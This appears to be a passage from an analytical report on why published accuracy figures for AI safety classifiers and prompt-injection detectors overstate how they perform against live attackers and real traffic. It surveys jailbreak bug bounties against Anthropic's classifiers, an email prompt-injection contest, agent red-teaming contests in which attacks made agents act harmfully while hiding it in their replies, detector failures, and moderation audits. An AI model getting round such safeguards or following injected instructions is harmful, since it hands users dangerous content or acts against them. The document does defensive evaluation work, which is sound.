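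The automated test used 5,681 generated jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons, built with methods absent from the classifiers' training data. Anthropic's blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 86% of the attempts succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them, so the classifiers stopped about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. They also raised the refusal rate on 5,000 ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points. Sharma and colleagues chose the two thresholds partly by recall on their jailbreak dataset, but with so few thresholds and thousands of attempts, any gap from reusing the data should be small.

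The first contest was a bug bounty on an earlier prototype. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that works on nearly every question in a field. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten with even half the detail an unrestricted model gives. Nine met that standard on more than six questions.

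However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service. Nobody could run a general chatbot with that refusal rate, so the contest result doesn't apply to a version people would use.

One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but it relied on a bug that let through up to 128 tokens (word fragments) after the output classifier had flagged the reply. Sharma and colleagues reasonably did not count this as a classifier failure. But a user of a deployed system would still have received the text, so measured recall can overstate protection even when the classifier makes no mistake.

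In February 2025, Anthropic let the public spend a week attacking a model guarded by classifiers, apparently the updated ones. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats over about 3,700 hours. Four got past all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's chart shows 339 people passing the first question, so the participant count probably leaves out those who failed it.

| Test | Version | Ordinary traffic refused | Result |
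|---|---|---|---|
| Automated, 5,681 attempts | Updated | 0.38 points more than without classifiers | Over 95% of attempts blocked |
| Bug bounty, 183 active participants | Prototype | About 44% | No report answered all ten questions |
| Public demonstration, 339 participants | Apparently updated | Presumably as in the automated test | Four people passed all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak |

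Subtracting one of these results from another would be a mistake, because the automated test counts attempts, while the contests count people or methods that succeeded on a whole series of questions. A classifier can block 95% of all attempts and still catch almost none from the one person with a universal jailbreak. The standards for success also differ, since an automated attempt counted if the reply covered a quarter of the topics in an unrestricted answer, while the bounty required half the score.

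All four people who finished the demonstration did so on the last two days. This timing would be unlikely if attempts were independent and had a constant success rate, so it suggests that participants were learning. Anthropic had also added prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 on the third day, which may have attracted more effort. The demonstration was easier than a real attack because an automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, and because Anthropic left the classifiers unpatched all week.

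### The 2026 successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared four later versions in further bug bounties. They call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if, on more than five of eight questions, it gets an answer that scores at least half as much as an unguarded model's. Their main measure is the number of these vulnerabilities per thousand red-team queries. To exclude people who were using the free access for something else, they counted queries only from participants whom the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time.

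| Version | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Vulnerabilities per thousand queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads prompt and reply together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one for suspicious chats | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
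| Probe first, then probe and classifier combined | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Participants found one vulnerability per 53,000 queries in the first version and one per 198,000 in the last. These rates measure how long attackers have to search. The last rate does not imply a recall of 99.9995%, because an attack counts once no matter how many of its queries get through, and a query that extracts one harmful answer counts only if it belongs to an attack that succeeds on most of the questions.

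The counts are also very small. If the last version were as vulnerable as the first, there would still be about a 15% chance of at most one discovery. For the last two versions, Anthropic also raised the top bounty, replaced half the questions and gave participants sample questions with grading criteria. Most of these changes should have helped attackers, so they probably don't explain the improvement.

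Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak for the third version. Expert red-teamers outside the bounty found one, though Cunningham and colleagues say it took substantial effort and automated tools. Whether a contest turns up a jailbreak depends on who takes part and how much time they have, so better-equipped attackers may succeed where participants did not.

The first row gives some idea of how much robustness is lost when the threshold is set to a usable level. Participants found no universal jailbreak for the prototype that refused 44% of traffic, but found four for this version, which refused 0.073%. These took 27 hours on average to find and got the model to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. The language models, questions and amount of effort also differed, so the threshold may not fully explain the difference in results.

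An earlier test with a fixed set of attacks had suggested the opposite. Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of the original bounty's attacks against an improved system that refused 1.74% of traffic, and fewer succeeded than against the prototype. They warned that nobody had designed those attacks to beat the improved system. Cunningham and colleagues likewise warn that developers who rely only on synthetic tests can overfit to them. They did some test-set tuning themselves, choosing the weights for combining two classifiers by attack success on the test set. Equal weights did almost as well, so the effect was probably slight.

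### Three detectors and the same attackers

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that compared detectors directly. Over two rounds, 839 participants sent emails to a simulated assistant and tried to make it send a message that its user hadn't asked for. To win, an email had to reach the assistant, avoid detection and trigger exactly the right action. Participants knew in general how each defence worked and saw which of these steps had succeeded.

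The contest had three kinds of detector. Microsoft's Prompt Shield is a classifier that reads only the text. TaskTracker is a probe that compares a language model's internal activity before and after the model reads the email. The third was a language model that the organisers instructed to judge whether an email contained an injection. After the contest, Abdelnabi and colleagues ran several versions of these detectors on every email that had triggered the assistant's email tool, whether or not a detector had caught it at the time. There were 25,323 such emails from the first round and 3,688 from the second.

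| Detector | Recall, first-round attacks | Recall, second-round attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier, version 1 | 60.4% | 42.5% |
| Text classifier, version 2 | 67.8% | 48.7% |
| TaskTracker with Phi-3 | 76.1% | 89.6% |
| TaskTracker with Phi-4 | 88.1% | 99.8% |
| TaskTracker with Phi-3.5 | 94.9% | 99.1% |
| Language-model judge | 99.4% | 96.5% |

Abdelnabi and colleagues give no earlier recall figures for these detectors, so we can't tell from the contest how much any published figure was overstated. Their nearest comparison is AgentDojo, a benchmark built from attack templates, where a simple text classifier held attack success to 8%. That was a different classifier, and the 8% also depends on how often the language model followed the attacks that reached it. They give a more direct comparison for Meta's SecAlign, a language model trained to resist injections. Attacks on it succeeded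 less than 5% of the time on earlier benchmarks and 32% of the time with emails from the contest.

Part of the difference between the detectors may come from where their thresholds were set. At the contest's thresholds, the text classifier flagged none of 1,000 harmless Enron emails, TaskTracker flagged 4.0% or 5.7% depending on the version, and the judge flagged 5.0%. A lower threshold would have raised the text classifier's recall. The replay may also have used different thresholds from the contest, so the recall and false positive figures may not reflect the same settings.

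Persistent teams could still beat the judge, despite the judge's 99.4%. On the most complex level, with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant, 32% of the teams that tried to beat the judge eventually succeeded, compared with 44% for TaskTracker and 60% for the text classifier. Across the first round, successful teams needed an average of 506 attempts to beat the judge, 159 for TaskTracker and 89 for the text classifier. The number of attempts varied widely. If every attempt had the same chance of success, the standard deviation would be about as large as the mean, but for the text classifier it was apparently 426, nearly five times the mean.

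The fall in detection rate between rounds is the closest measure here to an attack gap. Version 2 of the text classifier, which the organisers seem to have introduced for the second round, caught 67.8% of first-round attacks, written by people who had never faced it, and 48.7% of second-round attacks. But version 1's detection rate fell almost as much on the same emails, by 18 points compared with 19 for version 2. Either the emails that beat the new version also worked on the old one, or the second-round attacks were harder for text classifiers in general. The second explanation is plausible because the organisers had blocked close variants of first-round attacks, which pushed participants towards new ideas.

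All three versions of TaskTracker, by contrast, had higher recall in the second round. The assistant had stronger defensive instructions by then, so an email may have needed to be more forceful to trigger the tool, and such emails may be easier to detect from a model's internal activity. The same contest, with the same pool of participants, produced a large fall in recall for one kind of detector and a rise for another.

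Avoiding detection also seems to weaken an attack. In the first round, about 19% of the detected emails triggered the tool, compared with 4% of the undetected ones. This comparison is rough because the undetected group includes emails from levels that had no detector. Since a missed attack can still fail, multiplying miss rates over many attempts can overstate the danger. Combining detectors also helped. The text classifier, two versions of TaskTracker and the judge together caught 99.8% of the first-round attacks, but they also flagged 10% of the Enron emails.

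### Contests that test agents

The Gray Swan contest that supplied the 3.3% figure is the best known of its kind, but it provides little evidence about classifiers. According to Abdelnabi and colleagues, the contest added no external defences, so it measured how often attacks succeeded against the agents themselves. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents based on 22 language models, and they found successful attacks on every model for every kind of forbidden behaviour. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* also reports a 12.7% success rate, but that is per user session, and a session can contain several attempts.

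In its successor, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. To succeed, an attack generally had to make the agent take a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's reply. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) stresses in its post *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that at least one attack succeeded against every model. Classifiers and filters were outside the contest's scope, and Dziemian and colleagues asked vendors who normally run such filters to switch them off.

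The contest is still useful for understanding repeated attempts. Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts across 37 scenarios, of which 0.5%, or about 60, succeeded. These successes fell in 13 scenarios, compared with the roughly 30 we would expect if all the scenarios had been equally hard and attempted equally often.

A fixed set of attacks can also be harder to block than live attackers' attempts. Dziemian and colleagues collected 2,679 attacks that had each beaten at least one model and ran them on all the models. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 45% of them succeeded, compared with 8.5% of attempts in the contest. A developer who tested a guard model only on a collection like this could report lower recall than the guard would achieve against most attackers.

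Newer agents resist these attacks much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks against Anthropic's Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. It also reports that the success rate on a Gray Swan test allowing 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. A test with no successes doesn't rule out a real risk. If n independent attempts all fail, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 3/n, which is 2.3% for 129. The programmer Willison (2026) describes an open challenge in which 6,000 prompt injection attempts failed. The same rule gives a limit of 0.05%, and at that rate 1,000 attempts would still have a 39% chance of at least one success. Willison notes that even a long run of failures doesn't guarantee that a more sophisticated attack would fail.

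### Who the attackers are

Contest results may overstate the danger because the participants are unusually skilled and well paid. Anthropic chose its original bounty participants from 800 applicants, partly for their experience. In Gray Swan's 2026 contest, a few participants produced a disproportionate share of the successes. Participants could also see the conversation leading up to their attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

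The usual reply is that an attacker doesn't need much skill to copy an attack that works, and the 2026 contest supports this. One participant's set of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models, and attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 had success rates of 44% to 81% across the other models. But the same attack often failed when Dziemian and colleagues reran it on the model it had originally beaten, and a provider can block a known attack and its close variants, as the LLMail-Inject organisers did between rounds.

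The reply matters most for a public chatbot that anyone can join anonymously, especially when the forbidden answer is valuable to many people or a single success could do great harm. One skilled person can then supply everyone else until the provider notices. Developers of such systems should give more weight to contest results than to recall on a fixed set. If a contest found nothing, they should treat that as weaker evidence the less time and money went into it.

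The objection is stronger for a filter on ordinary comments, where few people try to beat it. Recall on fresh comments from the same platform is a better guide, and the main worry is a source gap. A company's internal assistant is similar if employees use it under their own names and know that someone reviews flagged messages.

Email agents fall in between. Anyone can send them thousands of messages, but a real sender usually gets much less feedback than the LLMail-Inject participants did. But an attacker who can buy the same product and practise on it has most of a contestant's advantages.

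A provider can also lower an attacker's chance of success by limiting the number of attempts. If a guard model catches 95% of attacks and the provider closes an account after three flagged prompts, an attacker with one account has about a 14% chance of getting an attack through before the account is closed, assuming attempts are independent. With ten accounts the chance rises to 79%, so the benefit depends on how hard it is to open new accounts.

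## Precision, missed cases and audits in deployed moderation

Closing an account after three flagged prompts makes sense only if most flags are correct. Published test results rarely show whether they are, because precision (the share of flags that are correct) depends on how common harmful items are. Developers often test on data in which a tenth or a half of the items are harmful, while in real traffic the share may be one in thousands.

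### Precision at real prevalence

Call the prevalence π, the recall R and the false positive rate F. Out of N items, a classifier correctly flags πRN and wrongly flags (1 − π)FN, so

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

The table applies this to a classifier with a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%.

| Prevalence | Harmful items flagged, per million items | Harmless items flagged, per million items | Precision |
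|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 475,000 | 5,000 | 99.0% |
| 1 in 10 | 95,000 | 9,000 | 91.3% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

In the last row, reviewers have to read about 106 flagged items for each harmful one they find.

Dividing the correct flags by the wrong ones gives a form that is easier to reason with:

correct flags / wrong flags = π/(1 − π) × R/F

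Here R/F is 95. Perfect recall would raise it only to 100, and precision when one item in 10,000 is harmful would go from 0.94% to 0.99%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% instead would raise precision to 49%. For rare harms, precision depends almost entirely on the false positive rate, and few tests measure that rate finely enough. The 3/n rule for failed attack attempts also applies to false alarms, so showing a rate below 0.01% takes 30,000 harmless items with no false alarms, while Young's test of ten guard models had 510 harmless items.

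Low precision matters less when a flag only triggers a closer look. Suppose a second classifier with the same recall and false positive rate checks everything the first one flags, and its errors are independent of the first one's. At a prevalence of one in 10,000, precision rises from 0.9% to 47%, while total recall drops from 95% to 90%. This is presumably one reason to use two-tier monitors like OpenAI's. In practice the second classifier will share some of the first one's mistakes, so the gain will be smaller.

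Dolhansky and colleagues dealt with the same problem in the Deepfake Detection Challenge. Half of their test clips were fake, but they thought that real traffic might contain less than one deepfake per million genuine videos. Nobody could build a test set with that ratio, so they proposed giving false positives extra weight:

weighted precision = TP / (TP + αFP)

TP and FP are the numbers of correctly and wrongly flagged videos. The weight α is the ratio of genuine to fake videos in real traffic, divided by the same ratio in the test set. On a balanced test set, α equals (1 − π)/π, and the result matches that of the formula above.

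Dolhansky and colleagues plotted weighted precision for α = 100, which still assumes that fakes are far more common than one in a million. When the winning model's threshold was set to catch 10% of the fakes among organic videos, 98% of the clips it flagged were fake. If half of the 5,000 organic clips were fake, it caught 250 fakes and raised 5 false alarms. With α = 100, those 5 false alarms count as 500, and precision falls to 33%. With the threshold set to catch 90% of the fakes, the same weighting lowers precision from 54% to about 1%.

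The 33% is also very uncertain because it rests on only five false alarms. A 95% interval for the expected number of false alarms runs from 1.6 to 11.7, which puts the weighted precision between 18% and 61%. Dolhansky and colleagues ranked contestants by log loss partly because weighted precision was so small and noisy.

### One threshold on several kinds of traffic

Recall and the false positive rate often change when a classifier moves from the test to real traffic, but the formula assumes they stay the same. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested three publicly released prompt-injection detectors: ProtectAI-v2 and the 86-million and 22-million-parameter versions of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2. Biswas set each detector's threshold so that it flagged only 1% of 399 harmless prompts from deepset, a public collection of standalone prompts, and kept that threshold for every test.

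The tests used deepset's own attacks and four other kinds of data. The first was 60 emails and tables with an added instruction to spread a scam or misinformation. The second was 150 documents containing an instruction that hijacks the model's task with a harmless request, such as to reply in emoji or in a cipher. The other two were 396 jailbreaks and 339 harmless prompts that contain words typical of attacks. In each table cell, the first figure is the share of attacks missed and the second is the false positive rate.

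| Test data | ProtectAI-v2 | Prompt-Guard-2, 86M | Prompt-Guard-2, 22M |
|---|---|---|---|
| deepset (source of the threshold) | 55% / 1% | 53% / 1% | 84% / 1% |
| Scams and misinformation in documents | 65% / 40% | 22% / 15% | 90% / 3% |
| Hijacking instructions in documents | 69% / 40% | 69% / 15% | 97% / 3% |
| Jailbreaks | 14% / 1% | 1% / 17% | 8% / 20% |
| Harmless prompts with trigger words | – / 46% | – / 19% | – / 13% |

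All three detectors missed more than half of the attacks even on the benchmark used to set the threshold, so much of the problem existed before the data changed. A false positive rate of 1% was a very demanding setting for them. On the other data, the miss rate and the false positive rate both changed a lot, and not always in the same direction. The larger Prompt-Guard missed almost no jailbreaks but flagged 17% of the harmless prompts in the same test.

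The threshold is based on very little data, since 1% of 399 prompts is four prompts. The detectors' actual false positive rate on prompts like deepset's could be from about 0.3% to 2.5%. This uncertainty is a weakness of the study, but it can't explain rates of 15% or 40%.

Overstated accuracy could lead an operator to expect much higher precision than they get. Suppose one document in a hundred contains a hijacking instruction. Based on ProtectAI's deepset results, an operator would expect 31% of flagged documents to contain one. With the error rates Biswas measured on documents, the share is 0.8%, slightly worse than the 1% expected from picking documents at random.

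A classifier can do badly at a fixed threshold because it can't separate attacks from harmless text or because the threshold is wrong. On the hijacking documents, ProtectAI had an AUC of 0.42, so it tended to score attacks lower than harmless documents, and no threshold would have made it useful. Biswas also tested a general language model, Qwen2.5-7B, with instructions to judge whether a text contained an injection. Its AUC was 0.91, but at the deepset threshold it missed about 80% of the same attacks and flagged only 0.1% of harmless documents, so the threshold was far too high for this kind of text. An operator could fix that by resetting the threshold on a sample of harmless documents from its own traffic, without collecting any attacks.

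Biswas's main finding is that each detector's average confidence that the attacks it missed were harmless was between 0.99 and 1.00 in every test with at least ten misses. Confidence here is one minus the detector's score. The high averages mostly follow from the thresholds, which were 0.028, 0.004 and 0.021. A missed attack is by definition one that scored below the threshold, so the average could not have been lower than about 0.97.

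Average scores over all attacks, caught or missed, are better evidence because they don't depend on the threshold. The larger Prompt-Guard gave the hijacking documents an average score of 0.003, and ProtectAI gave them 0.15. An application that interprets the score as a probability would treat most of these attacks as safe, and an operator who sends only borderline scores to human reviewers would miss most of them too.

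A standard calibration check, which compares scores with the actual share of attacks, can miss this. On the documents with scams and misinformation, the larger Prompt-Guard had an average calibration error of 0.06 over all items but 0.91 over the attacks alone. Harmless documents outnumbered attacks 778 to 60, so they largely determined the overall average.

Attacks that ProtectAI and the larger Prompt-Guard missed succeeded about as often as the ones they caught. To test whether the missed attacks were weaker, Biswas ran the 210 document attacks on two small language models with no other defence, and 41% to 43% of them worked. The two detectors had missed 53% to 68% of the successful attacks.

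The misses seem to depend on the text around an instruction as well as on the instruction itself. ProtectAI gave harmlessly worded hijacking instructions an average score of 0.52 when they stood alone and 0.07 inside a document. Length does not explain the drop, since the score was 0.60 with 600 characters of meaningless padding and 0.007 with 600 characters of ordinary text. A test using only standalone prompts would have revealed little of this effect. Prompt-Guard scored the same instructions near zero with or without a document, apparently because it responds to harmful wording.

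### Estimating what the classifier missed

An operator can measure precision by having reviewers check a sample of flagged items. Recall is much harder to measure, because it depends on harmful items that the classifier missed, and reviewers see mostly what it flagged. They could confirm 8,000 harmful items whether the classifier missed 100 others or 100,000. User complaints reveal some of the missed items but are a poor sample of them, because a person who gets a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon, for example, is unlikely to report it.

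Reviewing a random sample of unflagged items solves this in principle. Let T be the number of harmful items correctly flagged, U the number of unflagged items, n the size of the sample, and k the number of harmful items that reviewers find in it. Then

estimated number missed = U × k/n

estimated recall = T / (T + U × k/n)

If a service handles 10 million items, 10,000 of them harmful, and its classifier has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%, the classifier catches 8,000 harmful items and misses 2,000. The missed items make up roughly one in 4,900 of the about 9.9 million unflagged items. The table shows what reviewers would typically learn from samples of different sizes if they made no mistakes.

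| Unflagged items reviewed | Harmful items found, on average | 95% interval for recall after a typical result |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1 | 42% to 99% |
| 50,000 | 10 | 69% to 89% |
| 500,000 | 101 | 77% to 83% |

Reviewers would need about 1,400 hours to check the largest sample at ten seconds an item. If harmful items were ten times rarer, reviewers would need a sample ten times as large for the same precision. Even if they found no harmful items in a sample of 5,000, they could conclude only that recall was probably above 57%.

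Reviewers' own mistakes can distort the recall estimate, for the same reason that precision falls at low prevalence. Suppose they wrongly mark one harmless item in a thousand as harmful. In a sample of 50,000, they would find about 10 real misses and 50 false ones, and the estimated recall would be 40% instead of 80%. A second reviewer should therefore check every apparent miss, which adds little work because there are few of them.

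Operators can reduce the work by sampling more heavily where misses are more likely, such as among unflagged items with fairly high scores, and then correcting for the different sampling rates. In the example, if half of the misses were in the highest-scoring 1% of unflagged items, reviewers could find about a hundred of them by reading 10,000 of those items. But the other half would be spread over the remaining 9.8 million items, about one in 9,800. Biswas's results suggest that for some attacks nearly all the misses are in this lower-scoring group. An operator who samples only borderline scores will then overestimate recall and have no sign of the error.

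A sample of 500,000 becomes affordable when a model labels it instead of human reviewers. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company is using AI to help measure the prevalence of content that breaks its rules. This may well improve the estimates, but a measuring model that resembles the enforcement model will tend to miss the same items, and each missed item lowers both the measured prevalence and the number of removals. People would have to label part of the random sample to find out how often that happens.

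### Error rates in European transparency reports

The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires large online platforms in the European Union to publish accuracy indicators for their automated moderation. Until recently, each platform chose its own format. The European Commission then introduced common templates, and platforms published the first reports using them in February 2026, covering the second half of 2025. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collected the figures of the eight largest social media platforms.

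The last column below is not in the reports. It follows from the other three if they describe the same set of items. Missed items make up a share π(1 − R) of the total. With precision P, a classifier makes (1 − P)/P wrong flags for every correct one, so wrong flags make up πR(1 − P)/P. The two shares must add up to one minus the accuracy A, which gives

π = (1 − A) / [(1 − R) + R(1 − P)/P]

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied harmful share of the items tested |
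|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | At most about 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | At most about 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | Roughly 3% to 10% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | Around three quarters |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | No possible value |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | About 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | About 75% |
| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | About 1% |
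| YouTube, ads | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% | About 59% |

The platforms evidently measured error on very different data. Facebook's and Instagram's figures fit a sample of everything people post. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts the share of content removed worldwide at less than 1%, which is at least consistent with this. TikTok's figures fit a sample in which nearly everything broke the rules, perhaps because it consisted mostly of videos the system had already removed. On such a sample, a system that flagged everything would be about 96% accurate, which is higher than the 91.8% TikTok reported.

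The reported accuracy on YouTube's user content was 98.9%, but recall was 0.15%. If only about 1% of the items were harmful, a system that flagged nothing would have matched that accuracy. The recall is so low that it may be a reporting error, or YouTube may have counted harmful items very differently from the other platforms, but accuracy would look high in either case.

Snapchat's figures of 94% precision, 95% recall and 84% accuracy can't all describe the same set of items. With that precision and recall, accuracy would be at least 89.6%, even if the sample contained no correctly passed items. The figures may be averages over countries, or Snapchat may have measured them on separate samples.

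Ranking the platforms by recall would be a mistake because they may have measured it on different kinds of samples. Facebook's 52% is the kind of result one would expect from a sample that includes posts nobody had flagged. TikTok's 94% may have been measured mostly on removed videos, in which case it would be weak evidence about the videos its system never caught. If the companies did measure recall in these ways, Facebook's lower figure is more informative.

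The precision figures have a similar problem. If X measured accuracy, precision and recall on items of which 75% were harmful, its false positive rate was about 0.6%. If only one item in a hundred were harmful, the same system's precision would be roughly 60%, not 99.8%. If X instead took its precision figure from a review of real removals, that figure needs no correction, but the accuracy and recall figures are then in doubt.

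High precision can still leave many wrong removals. Social Media Today reports that TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them automatically, without human review. If the 97.6% precision from the previous half-year still applied, about 2.3 million of the automatic removals were mistakes.

Any of these systems could plausibly perform worse on harmful content in less common languages. The rules require figures for each of the EU's 24 official languages, but Trujillo and colleagues found that only Facebook and Instagram provided all 24. X provided figures for seven, while Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country instead. Pinterest gave no breakdown.

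Trujillo and colleagues also compared the reports with a public database in which platforms must record each moderation decision. YouTube reported acting on its own initiative 29.95 million times against user content for breaking its terms, but the database contained 0.17 million such actions. LinkedIn reported 4.01 million, against 0.15 million in the database. For Facebook, Instagram and Pinterest, the two counts were within about 10% of each other. Where the counts differ as much as they do for YouTube and LinkedIn, an outsider can't tell which decisions an error rate covers.

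Users' appeals to independent dispute bodies provide some outside evidence on moderation accuracy. According to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 cases involving major platforms and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they resolved. The people who appeal are a small and unusual group, so this is not an error rate for moderation as a whole. A precision of 97.6% would be compatible with the 52% if people whose posts were wrongly removed were about 44 times as likely to pursue a dispute as people whose posts broke the rules. That difference is large but not absurd, since people who know their posts broke the rules have little reason to appeal. Successful appeals against removals also provide no evidence about harmful posts that stayed up.

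### The Workado case

In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took action against the company Workado over its claim that its detector of AI-written text was 98% accurate. Workado had allegedly taken a result from one kind of text and advertised it for another. The detector isn't a safety classifier, but this error is familiar in safety testing.

The FTC announced in April that independent testing had shown Workado's product to be just 53% accurate on general-purpose content, and an official compared it to a coin toss. The testing was independent of Workado, but the model's developers had done it themselves. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, two students in Norway trained the model for an undergraduate thesis, using research abstracts of which half were written by people and half by ChatGPT. They then tested it on several kinds of text and published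 the results.

According to the complaint, the 98.3% came from academic text. On a mix of human-written and AI-written non-academic text, the model's best accuracy was 74.5%. The 53.2% is the model's recall, the share of AI-written non-academic text it caught. The usual summary of the case, a fall from 98% to 53%, therefore compares accuracy on academic text with recall on non-academic text. Accuracy fell by about 24 points.

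Recall fell further, by about 46 points on non-academic text. Hugging Face's *Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models*, which describes the students' models, reports a recall of 99.7% and a precision of 96.8% for the academic detector on research abstracts. The false positive rate may hardly have changed. It was about 3% on the abstracts. On the non-academic text it was about 4%, assuming that half of that text was AI-written and that the 74.5% and 53.2% figures come from the same test. A coin toss would have flagged half of the human-written text, so comparing the detector to one understates its performance, but this does not weaken the complaint about the advertising.

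Most of this fall is probably a source gap, because the students had never trained the model on blog posts, marketing copy, or text from the other AI systems that Workado named, such as Claude and Bard. The students published the weak results alongside the strong ones, so they did not overstate the model's accuracy. The FTC alleged that Workado advertised only the strong results and ran no tests of its own on the kind of text its customers submitted.

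The FTC's final order, approved by a vote of 3 to 0, bars Workado from making claims about how well its detectors work without competent and reliable evidence. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) explains that the evidence must be sufficient in "quantity, quality, and timeliness", and that the order covers detectors of AI-made images and video as well as text. Because the case ended in a settlement, no court ruled on how closely a test must match customers' use.

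### The Claude Fable 5 jailbreak reports

The students' tests at least had clear labels, since a person or a machine had written each text. With misuse monitors, people can disagree about whether the classifier missed anything. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers that block dangerous cybersecurity requests. Before the launch, testers, including teams from the US and British governments, spent thousands of hours attacking these safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. But within days of the release, a hacker claimed to have broken through. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that the company denied it was a real jailbreak.

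On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted sister model, Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a second report, by Amazon researchers who had got past the safeguards and had the model identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that showed how to exploit the flaw. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

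Anthropic agrees that the technique worked but disputes its importance. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes the flaws as minor and previously known, and says the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern. Anthropic later tested other models and found that many weaker ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could also produce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the outcome of these tests, but other researchers could repeat them on the publicly available models.

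The disagreement is partly about what the classifiers are for. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. The classifiers should block all requests in the first group and, for now, the second. They also block many in the third, such as requests to find flaws that other models can already find. This wider "safety margin" makes dangerous requests less likely to get through. Anthropic says the Amazon technique got past the classifiers only for requests in this margin.

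Measured recall depends heavily on which requests count as harmful. In a hypothetical test of 100 high-risk and 100 low-risk requests, a classifier blocks 99 of the high-risk requests and 60 of the low-risk ones. If only the high-risk requests count as harmful, recall is 99% and the 60 blocked low-risk requests are false positives. If both groups count as harmful, recall is 79.5% and those 60 blocks are correct. A developer and a regulator who define harm differently could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the classifier from the same results.

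During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier on the behaviour in the report, and says it blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. That figure measures performance against one known attack after a targeted fix, so it doesn't show how well the classifier blocks other attacks. Anthropic also says that researchers at the US government's CAISI examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

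The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic published the share of production traffic that its Constitutional Classifiers refused, but its post on Fable 5 doesn't include that figure for either the old or the new classifier. Since ordinary coding requests must far outnumber attacks, even a small increase in the false positive rate could mean that most of the newly blocked requests are harmless.

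## Turning the gaps into a discount

Companies can rarely test a safety classifier on their own traffic before choosing it, and often have only the developer's accuracy figure to go on. A standard correction to that figure would be useful, but subtracting a fixed number of percentage points won't work, because the same type of detector lost 1.2 points of accuracy on one unfamiliar dataset and 25.4 on another. The losses might follow a pattern on another scale.

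### Three scales for the same gap

Fomin's pairs of scores suit this question well because both scores in a pair come from the same dataset, one with that dataset in training and one without it. There are at least three ways to express the fall in accuracy. The simplest is to subtract one score from the other. The second is to divide the new error rate by the old one, which would give a constant if an unfamiliar source always multiplied mistakes by the same factor. The third uses log-odds. The log-odds of an accuracy p are ln(p / (1 − p)), so 50% has log-odds of 0 and 97% (odds of about 32 to 1) has log-odds of 3.48.

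| Dataset | Accuracy, familiar source | Accuracy, unfamiliar source | Fall in points | Errors multiplied by | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 | 41 | 3.94 |
| jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 | 5.6 | 2.04 |
| safeguard | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.46 |
| deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 | 1.1 | 0.15 |

No column is close to constant. The largest value is 21 times the smallest in points, 37 times in error ratios and 26 times in log-odds. The dataset with the largest value also depends on the scale. It is jayavibhav in points and mosscap in error ratios and log-odds.

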